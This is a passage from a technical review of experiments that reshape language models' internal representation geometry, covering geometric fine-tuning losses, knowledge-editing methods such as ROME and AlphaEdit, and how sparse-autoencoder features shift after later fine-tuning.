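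The training had therefore improved the model's representation of a quantity that the loss did not cover. Feucht and colleagues' account suggests why. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping in a different starting month changes the answer almost every time. Just after the block, the same swap succeeds about 80 percentage points less often, because the model has already combined the month and the offset into a sum. The circles that Todd and colleagues patched may be left over from a finished calculation. The LoRA acts much earlier, in layer 4, where a change could improve both these circles and the sum.

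On this reading, the failed patch leaves open whether clean circles are useful. Patching the same planes a layer or two earlier, before the addition, would test that. The failure does show that the supervised positions were a poor guide to what the edit had changed. Someone who monitored only those planes would have missed the change that improved the answers, and could have missed a harmful change in the same way.

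Line breaking gives a similar result, but the change is spread across more directions. Patching the supervised helix lowered the error only from 13.5 characters to 12.9. Patching the 16 most changed directions raised it to 16.1, and patching 64 had almost no effect. Recovering 68% of the improvement required patching 1,024 directions, a quarter of the activation's dimensions.

Part of the explanation may be that the probes and the model use different directions. Removing the supervised helix from the original model had little effect at the widths used in training. Removing the three directions in which the average positions varied most raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5. But training an ideal helix in those three directions hardly helped, leaving an error of 13.2, while enlarging the existing curve there reduced the error to 9.6. The later layers may depend on irregularities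 an ideal helix would smooth away.

The months training also changed circles that it did not target. At layer 18, the sum became clearer on circles of the base-10 periods and changed little at most others. By layer 22, it was also clearer at periods of 14, 25 and 33, where the original model's circles were weak or absent. Ordinary fine-tuning had the same effect, so it isn't specific to geometric supervision. Todd and colleagues did not test whether these extra circles affect any answers.

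### Costs on unrelated tasks

An edit whose effects spread this far could easily have damaged other abilities. Todd and colleagues checked each fine-tuned model on general text and two standard exams, averaging over three seeds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.75 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
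| Months, geometry | 7.75 | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Months, answers | 7.78 | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Line breaks, geometry | 7.94 | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| Line breaks, ordinary | 7.80 | 64.9% | 52.5% |

The months training did no measurable harm. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a difference of half a point is well within chance.

Helix training lowered the MMLU score by 2.9 points, too large a drop to be sampling error on around 14,000 questions, and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The two line-breaking models used the same layers, rank and training documents, and differed only in the training loss. Geometric supervision thus improved line breaking less than the other loss did, and harmed performance elsewhere more.

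A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning for line breaks trained the model to predict every next token in web documents, which penalizes damage to general language ability. The geometric loss has no such term. The loss for months also lacked one, but that edit changed a single layer and applied its loss only at the end of short questions. The helix edit changed six layers and applied its loss at every token, while also trying to halve the scatter. This could have damaged any other information stored along the same directions. Adding a term for next-token prediction would show whether the drop in MMLU score is avoidable, though the training would then no longer rely on geometry alone.

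These benchmarks may also be too broad to detect the harm that the months edit is most likely to cause. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses the same small group of neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Silencing 28 of them cut its accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Changing these neurons' inputs could help or harm all four tasks, and neither MMLU nor GSM8K tests weekdays, hours or plain addition separately.

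## Penalising angles in reversal learning and in low-resource languages

Todd and colleagues pulled Llama's representations toward a fixed shape. A looser kind of training penalises only the angles between representations, or how unevenly they fill the space, and leaves their positions to be learned. Two experiments from 2026 used this approach, and both largely produced the intended geometry. Models in one experiment became much better at detecting a change in the rules of a game, but scores on tests in African languages stayed almost the same in the other.

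Neither experiment used an SAE. Both changed the model's weights and measured angles between activations. Those angles can change while the angles between decoder directions stay the same.

### A game with hidden rules

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang had models play a game with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". The model answers "left" or "right" to each word, and a correct answer earns 25 or 5 dollars. Every 15 to 32 turns, the correct answers for all four words flip without warning. A model that treats each word separately has to relearn all four, while one that has learned that there are two sets of rules, or contexts, needs to see only one flipped answer to get the other three words right.

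The game comes from a study of monkeys by Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Zeng and Wang adapted it for language models by writing the history as text, with one line per turn giving the word, the correct answer and the reward. They tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After each flip, they checked the model's answer to the second word to come up, whose new correct answer the model had not yet been shown. A session counted as showing inference if these answers were correct significantly more often than chance, which takes 10 out of 12 in a session with 12 flips. Only 16.2% of sessions passed.

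### The parallelism score

The context, the correct answer and the reward can each take two values, which makes eight conditions. Averaging the activations for each condition gives eight points. To score context, pair each of the four points from one context with a point from the other, and take the difference $\Delta$ between the two points in each pair. The parallelism score, which Bernardi and colleagues introduced, is the average cosine between these differences:

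$$PS = \max_{\text{pairings}}\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{a<b}\cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

There are 24 ways to pair the points, and the score uses the best one. The score is 1 if a change of context always shifts the activation in the same direction, and close to 0 if the points are placed randomly in a space with many dimensions.

Suppose two conditions sit at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ in one context and at $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ in the other. Each condition differs by $(0,1)$ between contexts, so the cosine between the two differences is 1. The four points form the same parallelogram as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". Moving the last point to $(2,1)$ changes the second condition's difference to $(1,1)$ and lowers the cosine to 0.71.

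When the differences are parallel, a classifier trained to recognise the context in some conditions can also recognise it in others. Brain activity can carry information about the context without having this property. Bernardi and colleagues found that in one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained on all the conditions identified the context about 90% of the time, but a classifier trained on only some of them did no better than chance on the rest. *The shape of our thoughts* describes a follow-up with 17 epilepsy patients, in which the hippocampus represented context in a form that generalised across conditions when patients could infer the rules.

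In the language models, the score for context averaged 0.55 in sessions with inference and 0.47 in sessions without it. Zeng and Wang trained models on the layout alone to find out whether the layout helps cause the inference.

### Training on parallel differences alone

Their loss penalises any angle between differences that should be parallel. Up to a scaling factor, it is

$$L = \sum_{v}\sum_{a<b}\big(1-\cos(\Delta^v_a, \Delta^v_b)\big)$$

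where $v$ runs over context, answer and reward. Each has four differences and therefore six pairs, so the loss contains 18 cosines. Zeng and Wang trained LoRA matrices on this loss with the language-modelling loss switched off.

The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Accuracy on the second word after a flip rose from 45% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers and rewards did better on both measures, with inference in 76.1% of sessions and 77% accuracy.

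The gain in accuracy depended on which layers were penalised. Penalising only the lower third raised accuracy by 4.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Penalising the middle third raised it by 16.6 points, the upper third by 20.6, and all layers by 17.8. Context was also most parallel in the upper layers of the original models, so the penalty worked best where this structure was already strongest. But a loss on lower layers can train only the weights up to those layers, so part of the difference may come from training less of the network.

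The comparison between layers is the closest to a control for the loss itself. Zeng and Wang's other controls concern the original models. For example, the link between inference and parallel context directions remained after they equalised the lengths of the activations, and the directions were less parallel on turns the model got wrong. The loss sorts activations by the true context, correct answer and reward, which gives the model much of the information that ordinary fine-tuning uses. Training with shuffled labels would help show how much of the gain depends on that information, but they don't report such a control.

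The loss's target also differed from the layout found in successful sessions. In the original models, the directions for answer and reward were less parallel in sessions with inference than in sessions without it. The loss pushed the directions for all three variables toward parallel, so its answer and reward terms may have been unhelpful. A loss with only the context term would test this.

The loss also doesn't keep the variables separate. If context adds 4 to a point's position on a line, answer adds 2 and reward adds 1, the eight points fall at 0 to 7, every cosine is 1 and the loss is zero. A single threshold still separates the contexts, but no single threshold separates the answers. Context remained readable after the real training, so the layout did not collapse completely, but the published results don't show how readable the answers and rewards were.

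Zeng and Wang did not measure general language ability after training, and nothing in their loss discouraged damage to it. The same was true of Todd and colleagues' helix training, which lowered Llama's MMLU score. Zeng and Wang's game would not reveal such damage because the score depends only on whether the model prefers "left" or "right", so a model that could no longer write a sentence might still pass.

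Parallel differences could reduce the number of features an SAE needs. If a change of context always adds the same vector, one feature can represent it, whereas shifts that vary by word would require several. But nobody has trained an SAE on these models to see whether such a feature appears.

### Spreading out the activations of African languages

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) studies 30 languages in nine models and finds a crowding problem. The less text a language has on the web, the more its tokens' activations in the final layer point in the same direction. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the average cosine similarity between activations was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B but only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B.

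Meyer and Buys tried to correct this during continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on next-token prediction. They adapted each of the nine models separately to ten African languages. The amount of text ranged from 6 million words (Oromo) to 152 million (Hausa). They compared two penalties on the final layer with ordinary training.

The cosine penalty adds the average cosine between the activations $h_i$ of the $M$ tokens in a batch:

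$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_j) \;=\; \Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|}\Big\|^2 - \frac{1}{M}$$

The right-hand side shows that the penalty depends only on the average of the activations after scaling each to length 1. A model can lower the penalty by removing whatever the activations all share. For example, $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting 10 from the first coordinate of each leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which have a cosine of −1, but the distance between the two points is still 2.

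The isotropy penalty encourages the model to use its dimensions evenly. It builds on a score by Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the variances of the activations along their $n$ principal axes, the score simplifies to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}, \qquad k = \frac{(\sum_i v_i)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

where $k$ is the effective number of dimensions in use. With nine dimensions, five of them equally used and four unused, $k$ is 5 and the score is 0.5. Shifting every activation by the same vector has no effect on it. The penalty is 1 minus a version of this score that Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, adapted for small batches.

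### What moved and what stayed put

The table gives the change in each penalty's own measure from the original model, followed by average test scores in percent:

| Model | Cosine, with cosine penalty | IsoScore, with isotropy penalty | Score before training | Ordinary training | Cosine penalty | Isotropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.278 | +0.014 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
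| Gemma 3 1B | −0.222 | +0.029 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.620 | +0.004 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.176 | +0.022 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.491 | +0.006 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.204 | +0.014 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.202 | +0.027 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.691 | +0.001 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
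| Gemma 3 12B | −0.180 | +0.005 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 |

Each penalty moved its own measure in the intended direction and left the other almost unchanged. With the isotropy penalty, the average cosine stayed within 0.07 of its value after ordinary training. The IsoScore changes were small. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a rise of 0.027 means about 110 more in effective use. In Qwen3 8B, the penalty added only about four.

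The separation is less clear in Gemma. The cosine penalty lowered the 12B model's IsoScore by 0.009, ordinary training lowered it by 0.004, and the isotropy penalty raised it by only 0.005. Rudman and Eickhoff had already found in three BERT-type models that a cosine penalty shifts the average activation, mainly along one dimension, without making the models use their dimensions more evenly.

The average cosine and IsoScore of the other layers also hardly changed. Meyer and Buys conclude that the intervention is local, but an average can stay the same while individual pairs of tokens move closer or further apart.

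If the cosine penalty mostly removes a shared vector in these models as well, a change in the SAE decoder's constant term $b_{dec}$ could account for most of the edit. The average cosine between activations could then fall by 0.69 without any change in the decoder directions or the angles between features.

### Scores by model and language

The tests cover drawing inferences from sentences, multiple-choice knowledge questions and school maths. A model that guessed on the first two and solved no maths problems would average 19.4%. The four smallest models scored at most 21.7% after training, so these tests could hardly have detected a benefit from either penalty.

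Among the five larger models, the cosine penalty raised Gemma 3 4B's score by 0.4 points and three others' by 0.1, and lowered Qwen3 4B's by 0.1. The tables don't show how much scores varied across training runs. Meyer and Buys call the gains marginal, but point to larger gains on maths.

Those gains depend heavily on a few languages. With solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3 8B's average maths score rose from 9.0% to 9.6%, and Hausa supplied about 70% of the increase. When the model reasoned step by step, its Hausa score rose from 16.8% to 23.2% with either the cosine penalty or the isotropy penalty, so the cosine between tokens is unlikely to explain the improvement. The published averages also match those for nine languages, without Amharic. On the same maths test, the cosine penalty lowered the Amharic score from 16.8% to 15.6% with step-by-step reasoning and from 12.8% to 10.8% without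 it. Including Amharic cuts the average gain from 0.6 points to 0.4.

Earlier results are mixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* that models with more widely spread activations predict text better, and that training activations to move apart improved prediction. Rudman and Eickhoff found that making BERT-type models use their dimensions less evenly helped on most tasks. On one inference task, the cosine penalty cut the accuracy of ALBERT, one of these models, from 71.3% to 66.0%. Meyer and Buys also tried rewarding uneven use and saw no benefit.

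### Whether the intended geometry brings the intended behaviour

In the African-language experiment, moving a model's geometry further in the intended direction did not reliably improve its score more. The cosine penalty changed Qwen3 8B's geometry the most but raised its score by only 0.1 points, while Gemma 3 4B's geometry changed less than a third as much and its score rose four times as much. Meyer and Buys infer from the cosine penalty's slightly better results that separating tokens matters more than using dimensions evenly. But the two penalties' results differ by less than 0.1 points on average, and the isotropy penalty barely changed some of the models.

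The results were more encouraging in the reversal game. Applying the penalty to the upper layers raised the parallelism score for context in those layers to about 0.87 and accuracy to about 66%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77% accuracy with a score of 0.64, measured across all layers. The comparison is rough because the two scores cover different layers, but the models clearly needed something besides parallel directions to play well.

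The most likely reason the outcomes differ is that Zeng and Wang's penalty used labels for the variables the game depends on. The cosine penalty pushes all tokens apart whether or not their meanings are related, much as a perpendicularity penalty on a dictionary treats all overlapping features alike. Applying the cosine penalty to the reversal game would show whether spreading activations out helps there without labels.

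A stronger isotropy penalty could also do harm. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed the roughly 5% of channels with unusually large activations, and perplexity rose from 10 to over a million. Removing the same number of random channels raised it only to 35. Deleting channels is far more drastic than Meyer and Buys's penalty, but the result shows that uneven use of dimensions can be essential to a model. Meyer and Buys tested each model only in the language they had just trained it on, so they would not have noticed any damage to its English or other languages.

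## Knowledge edits that distort distances between entities

Knowledge editing alters a model's weights to change a single fact, such as who the prime minister is. It can also shift the relations among many representations as a side effect, whereas Zeng and Wang, like Meyer and Buys, set out to change angles. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (first circulated in 2024), edited single facts in a small transformer. Some edits cut its accuracy on unrelated facts by more than 60 percentage points and distorted the distances among its representations. The researchers call this distortion representation shattering. They measured distances between activations and did not use an SAE.

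### Three rings of invented entities

Nishi and colleagues invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three random circular orders, or rings. Within each ring, eight relations link an entity to those one, two, three and four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these links, so it had to learn, for example, which entity is two steps clockwise from entity 7 on the second ring.

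The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen, depending on the ring. It did equally well on facts it could only infer by reversing a relation. On unseen combinations of two relations, it scored 79% to 94%. Its activations also formed rings, with the entities in the right order.

Their main editing method was ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats a matrix $W$ in a feed-forward block as a lookup table that turns a key vector, which identifies the entity, into a value vector, which carries the answer. To change the answer for the key $k_*$, ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output becomes

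$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary on ordinary inputs. If keys have length 1 and vary equally in all directions, the fraction is just the cosine between the two keys. An entity whose key has a cosine of 0.3 with the edited one then receives 30% of the change. This is interference again, now written into the weights.

The toy model had little room to avoid spillover because its embeddings have only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities. By the Welch bound, the root-mean-square cosine between them can't fall below 0.20, which is ten times the lower bound for the Gemma dictionary that Miller and colleagues used. The keys come from a wider layer, but spillover is still likely to be worse in the toy model than in a large language model.

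### Measuring the distortion

To measure the damage, Nishi and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of entity representations before and after an edit. If $D_\varnothing$ is the original distance matrix and $D_*$ the new one, the distortion is

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose three entities are all at distance 1 from one another, and an edit moves one of them to distance 2 from the other two. The original distance matrix has six entries of 1 and zeros on the diagonal, so its norm is $\sqrt{6}$. The edit changes two of the distances by 1, and each appears twice in the matrix, so the norm of the change is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and $R = 2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.82$.

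Rotating all the representations together leaves $R$ at zero. Doubling every distance gives $R = 1$ without changing any angle between entities, so $R$ can be large even when a shape hasn't broken up. Swapping two entities on a ring also raises $R$, although the ring as a whole looks the same.

### Damage at different edit distances

An edit of distance 1 replaces an answer with the entity next to it on the ring. Nishi and colleagues made 25 false edits at each distance from 1 to 4. The table shows the average effect on a ring that contained neither the edited fact nor any fact the editing method was meant to preserve. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert many facts at once.

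| Edit distance | ROME, recall | ROME, two-step inference | ROME, R | MEMIT, recall | MEMIT, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 points | −6.7 points | 1.84 | −1.2 points | 1.85 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −74.9 | 21.89 | −51.9 | 7.49 |
| 3 | −76.1 | −81.4 | 26.52 | −64.0 | 8.35 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −80.6 | 28.68 | −70.3 | 7.70 |

Accuracy on reversed relations fell by almost exactly as much as recall. Each edit concerned one of 2,048 entities, so nearly all of the loss must have come from the other entities.

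The published table doesn't label $R$ as a plain ratio or a percentage. A percentage is more plausible, because as a ratio, 1.84 would mean that distances typically changed by almost twice their original size while recall fell by less than two points.

Damage grows with distance, but most of the growth occurs between distances 1 and 2. The largest possible distance on a ring of this size is 1,024, so the experiment covers only the shortest edits. $R$ stops tracking the damage beyond distance 2. Between distances 2 and 4, MEMIT's loss in recall grew by 18 points while its $R$ barely changed. With AlphaEdit, a method that tries to confine each update to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, recall got worse between distances 3 and 4 while $R$ fell from 7.60 to 6.99.

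Accuracy also fell when Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly. Recall on the untouched ring dropped by 22 points on average, and two-step inference by 32. So an edit can do damage even when the new fact is consistent with the rest of the graph. Across these corrections, $R$ accounted for about 90% of the variation in the loss of accuracy.

Nishi and colleagues argue, without claiming formal proof, that choosing the edit distance is close to intervening on the geometry itself, which would make the distortion a cause of the losses. Alternatively, the size of the weight change could cause both the distortion and the losses. ROME adjusts $v_*$ until the model gives the new answer, and an answer further round the ring probably takes a larger adjustment. Adding random changes of the same size to the weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

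### Months and cities in pretrained models

To test whether the effect occurs in a real language model, the same researchers used MEMIT to insert false facts about the calendar into Llama 3 8B Instruct. One edit might teach the model that August, rather than September, is eight months after January. They made 36 edits, in batches of four, for each error size from one to three months. The larger the error, the more the ring of months deformed and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam.

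The bent ring of months is unlikely to have caused most of that loss, because few exam questions can depend on the order of the months. Feucht and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B doesn't even use its ring to add months. In the edited model, the ring probably deformed alongside other representations that matter more for the exam.

In Mamba 2.8B, a language model with a different architecture, the ring of months also deformed more after larger errors, but the researchers didn't run the exam on it. They then used ROME on GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 European cities to another country. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's representations produced an $R$ about 15% higher on average than moving it to the nearest one, a much weaker effect than in the toy model.

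### What builds up over a sequence of edits

In practice facts keep changing, so an editor has to update the same model again and again. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, studied what accumulates over such a sequence. Their measure, $R_k$, is different from $R$ despite the similar name. It looks at one principal direction of the activations at a time and compares the change along it with the direction's usual size:

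$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $c_k$ is the change along direction $k$, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the original activations in that direction across $n$ samples. A change of 0.05 gives an $R_k$ of 0.005 where activations are typically around 10, but 5 where they are around 0.01. So a small edit can be much larger than the original activations in the directions where those are smallest, and can drown out whatever the model stores there.

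In the worst case, where every edit pushes a direction the same way by 2% of its usual size, $R_k$ reaches 2 after 100 edits. If the pushes had random signs, it would typically reach only about 0.2. The calculation also assumes that the principal directions stay in place, but Ren and colleagues found that they don't. They compared the space spanned by the ten strongest directions in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B before and after editing with ROME. The cosine between the old and new spaces was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.96 at the end of the full sequence.

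They also report that a single edit often pushes $R_k$ above 1 in nearly every direction, but this may be a measurement error. At layer 30 of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, four different editing methods all changed the activations by the same average amount, 7.19 or 7.20. At layer 31, the averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.70, and only one of 4,096 directions had an $R_k$ above 1. Different methods are unlikely to agree so closely at one layer and so little at the next. A difference between the runs before and after editing that is unrelated to the edits could explain this pattern.

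To connect distortion with behaviour, Ren and colleagues correlated the typical $R_k$ after different numbers of edits with three scores: reliability (how often the model gives the new answer), locality (how well it keeps its answers to unrelated questions), and portability (how well it reasons with the new fact). WISE, the third method in the table, writes edits into added parameters.

| Method | Reliability | Locality | Portability |
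|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| WISE | −0.77 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME and MEMIT, but the published p-values imply only nine data points per method. Any measure that rises steadily over a sequence of edits will correlate with any measure that steadily worsens, so these correlations can't show that the distortion caused the damage. For AlphaEdit, none of the three correlations is distinguishable from zero.

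Ren and colleagues warn that a large $R_k$ "does not directly imply behavioral failure" and treat it as a sign of structural risk. In their results, for example, after 100 AlphaEdit edits to the DeepSeek model, the cosine between the old and new spaces of the 100 strongest directions at layer 30 had fallen to 0.45, yet accuracy on mathematical reasoning stayed close to the original model's. With ROME, average accuracy on the same kind of problems had dropped by only 2.7 points after 10 edits but was close to zero after 100.

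The edits themselves can also be lost. ROME's reliability in the DeepSeek model was 36% for single edits and 1% after a long sequence, while AlphaEdit's went from 43% to 46%. A baseline that leaves the weights unchanged and looks up the new facts in a separate store scored 85% and 90%. Ren and colleagues conclude that parameter editing gives up stability for faster inference, but they don't rule out better-constrained versions.

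### Sequential edits that limit the distortion

The closest measure to a table of cosines between features comes from Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*. They tracked the angles $\theta_{ij}$ between the weight vectors of neurons in the edited matrix, using a quantity called hyperspherical energy. With the exponent they use in their analysis, it is

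$$E = \sum_{i \neq j}\frac{1}{2 - 2\cos\theta_{ij}}$$

Each ordered pair of vectors contributes 1 to the energy $E$ when the vectors are 60° apart and 3.7 when they are 30° apart, so $E$ rises when neurons bunch together. Over 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with six methods, drops in performance coincided with sharp swings in $E$. Most methods had failed well before 3,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues also prove, for small edits and perpendicular inputs of length 1, that a change in energy sets a minimum on how far the matrix's outputs move. But a steady energy doesn't make an edit safe, because rotating all the neurons' weight vectors together leaves the energy unchanged and can still disrupt the outputs. Their remedy, SPHERE, weakens the part of each update that lies along the strongest directions of the original weights. It improved editing performance by 16% on average over the best existing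 method they tested.

Editing can avoid collapse even with long passages of text, which are harder to insert than single facts. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that distorting the learned geometry impairs a model, so it penalizes changes along the directions that the model's inputs use most. After 500 sequential edits to Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical had gone from 83.6% to 82.5%, and accuracy at recognizing paraphrases was still 76.5%. Three competing methods had fallen to near zero on both tasks. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports that both the new facts and unrelated knowledge were largely intact after 10,000 sequential edits. Its method blocks changes along a core set of directions.

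These successes support protecting the directions that a model relies on most, but they don't show that the pairwise distances themselves need protecting. Penalizing edits that disturb heavily used directions keeps the layer's ordinary outputs stable, which alone would preserve both the distances and the model's abilities.

### From accidental distortion to deliberate edits

ROME's formula implies that any input resembling the edited one receives part of the change. Similarly, removing one direction harmed an overlapping feature in Samanta and colleagues' toy network. Someone who changes a model's weights to move two features apart should therefore also measure distances among many representations outside the target pair and test the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

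The loss for a deliberate edit, however, can include a term to keep the other distances fixed, whereas ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't control those distances directly. A deliberate edit may also distort the geometry in a useful way. Todd and colleagues aimed to enlarge Llama's number circles by 45%, and the model got much better at adding months. If every distance in those planes had grown by 45%, $R$ there would have been 0.45, but the size of a distortion doesn't show whether it is useful or harmful.

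None of these studies measured the distances between SAE features. For an SAE trained before the edit, $R$ would be exactly zero even if the model had collapsed, because the edit doesn't change the SAE's dictionary. Training a new SAE on the edited model would allow the dictionary to change, but dictionaries also differ between training runs on the same model, as Paulo and Belrose found. A fair test would be to train several SAEs on each version of the model, match their features, and check whether the distances differ more between the edited and original models than between two training runs on the original.

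## How later fine-tuning moves features

Developers often train a model again after changing its weights, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Nobody appears to have tested whether an edit to the geometry of SAE features would survive further ordinary training. The available evidence is indirect and comes from other kinds of edits and from unedited models. This evidence concerns edits to the model's weights, since training the model doesn't change the angles in an edited SAE dictionary.

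### What happens to other edits

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues ran the closest experiment in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025). They inserted up to 10,000 facts into a model, fine-tuned it on unrelated questions, and checked whether it still gave the new answers. In Llama 2 7B, the success rate of 1,000 edits made with AlphaEdit fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after LoRA fine-tuning, or to 24.4% after fine-tuning all the weights. But the same full fine-tuning left 1,000 MEMIT edits almost intact in GPT-J, an older model (99.1% before, 98.7% after).

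AlphaEdit's edits usually survived LoRA training less well than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, AlphaEdit lost 35 percentage points and MEMIT lost 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning loss does not protect the unused directions that AlphaEdit writes to. If so, the property that keeps an edit from disturbing the rest of the model also makes it fragile. Similarly, when Samanta and colleagues' toy network no longer output a feature, that feature faded once the encoder could train.

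If a penalty was used to set the geometry, it may also need to stay on during later training to preserve it. Miller and colleagues concluded from their experiments that features don't become perpendicular on their own. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* reports a related pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. That 2026 study used a penalty to keep image classes apart and the dimensions evenly used. Training stayed stable with the penalty, but accuracy rose and then fell during fine-tuning without it. The study didn't switch the penalty off partway through, which would have been a more direct test.

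*GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which gives a language model a vocabulary of human movements, is a more encouraging case. The vectors for these movements started out nearly perpendicular, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.0005. After fine-tuning, the average for the model's movement vectors was still only 0.0022. However, the system was designed around an orthogonality loss, so this result is weak evidence about training without one.

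Later training may preserve an edit if it rewards the same geometry. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ordinary fine-tuning on month questions made Llama's base-10 number circles cleaner without a geometric loss term, raising their fit to ideal circles by an average of 0.23 (where 1 is perfect). More training of that kind would probably maintain an edit toward cleaner circles. Ordinary training improved the character-counting helix much less.

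Fine-tuning might preserve an edit that its loss neither favours nor penalises. When Meyer and Buys trained models on African languages without a penalty, the average cosine between final-layer activations changed by at most 0.105, and in every model it changed less than with the cosine penalty. But those models had not been edited beforehand, and an edited model could change faster if reducing the language-modelling loss moves it back toward its original geometry.

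An editor can't assume that a small edit will last longer than a large one. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) found that how much a representation drifted later depended on how winding its path had been during training, and that the distance it had moved didn't predict the drift.

### Small shifts that switch features

Even when activations barely move, the features that an SAE finds in them can change a great deal. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. Three used 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling used only 50. SAEs trained on the original model stayed frozen throughout. The table gives the average cosine between each token's state before and after training, using the largest SAEs, with 262,144 features:

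| Training task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, SAE features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for the lowest figure, without explaining the difference.

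These SAEs use a JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's score if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Suppose an activation has four numbers. The SAE subtracts a constant 10 from the first, and three features read the other three, each with a threshold of 2:

$$(10,\ 2.1,\ 1.9,\ 3) \;\to\; (2.1,\ 0,\ 3)$$

$$(10,\ 1.9,\ 2.1,\ 3) \;\to\; (0,\ 2.1,\ 3)$$

Fine-tuning has changed two of the numbers in the activation by 0.2 each, and the cosine between the activations before and after is 0.9997. But one feature has switched off and another on, so the cosine between the feature activations before and after is only 0.67. The SAE's reconstruction moves about ten times as far as the activation does.

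Thresholds can therefore exaggerate a change. Chopra interprets the low feature cosines as a real shift in meaning that doesn't show in the raw activations, but some of the drop could come from features that were already close to their thresholds. Adding random shifts of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the drop this explains. The raw cosines, meanwhile, understate the change. For two activations of equal length, a cosine of 0.96 means that the difference between them is 28% of that length. A large component shared by all activations, like the 10 in the example, also keeps the cosine high.

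Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. After training on inference between sentences, 40% of the switched features at layer 22 concerned code. But that 40% is only four features, because the analysis kept the ten most often switched features for each unusually disruptive direction of change, and there was only one such direction here.

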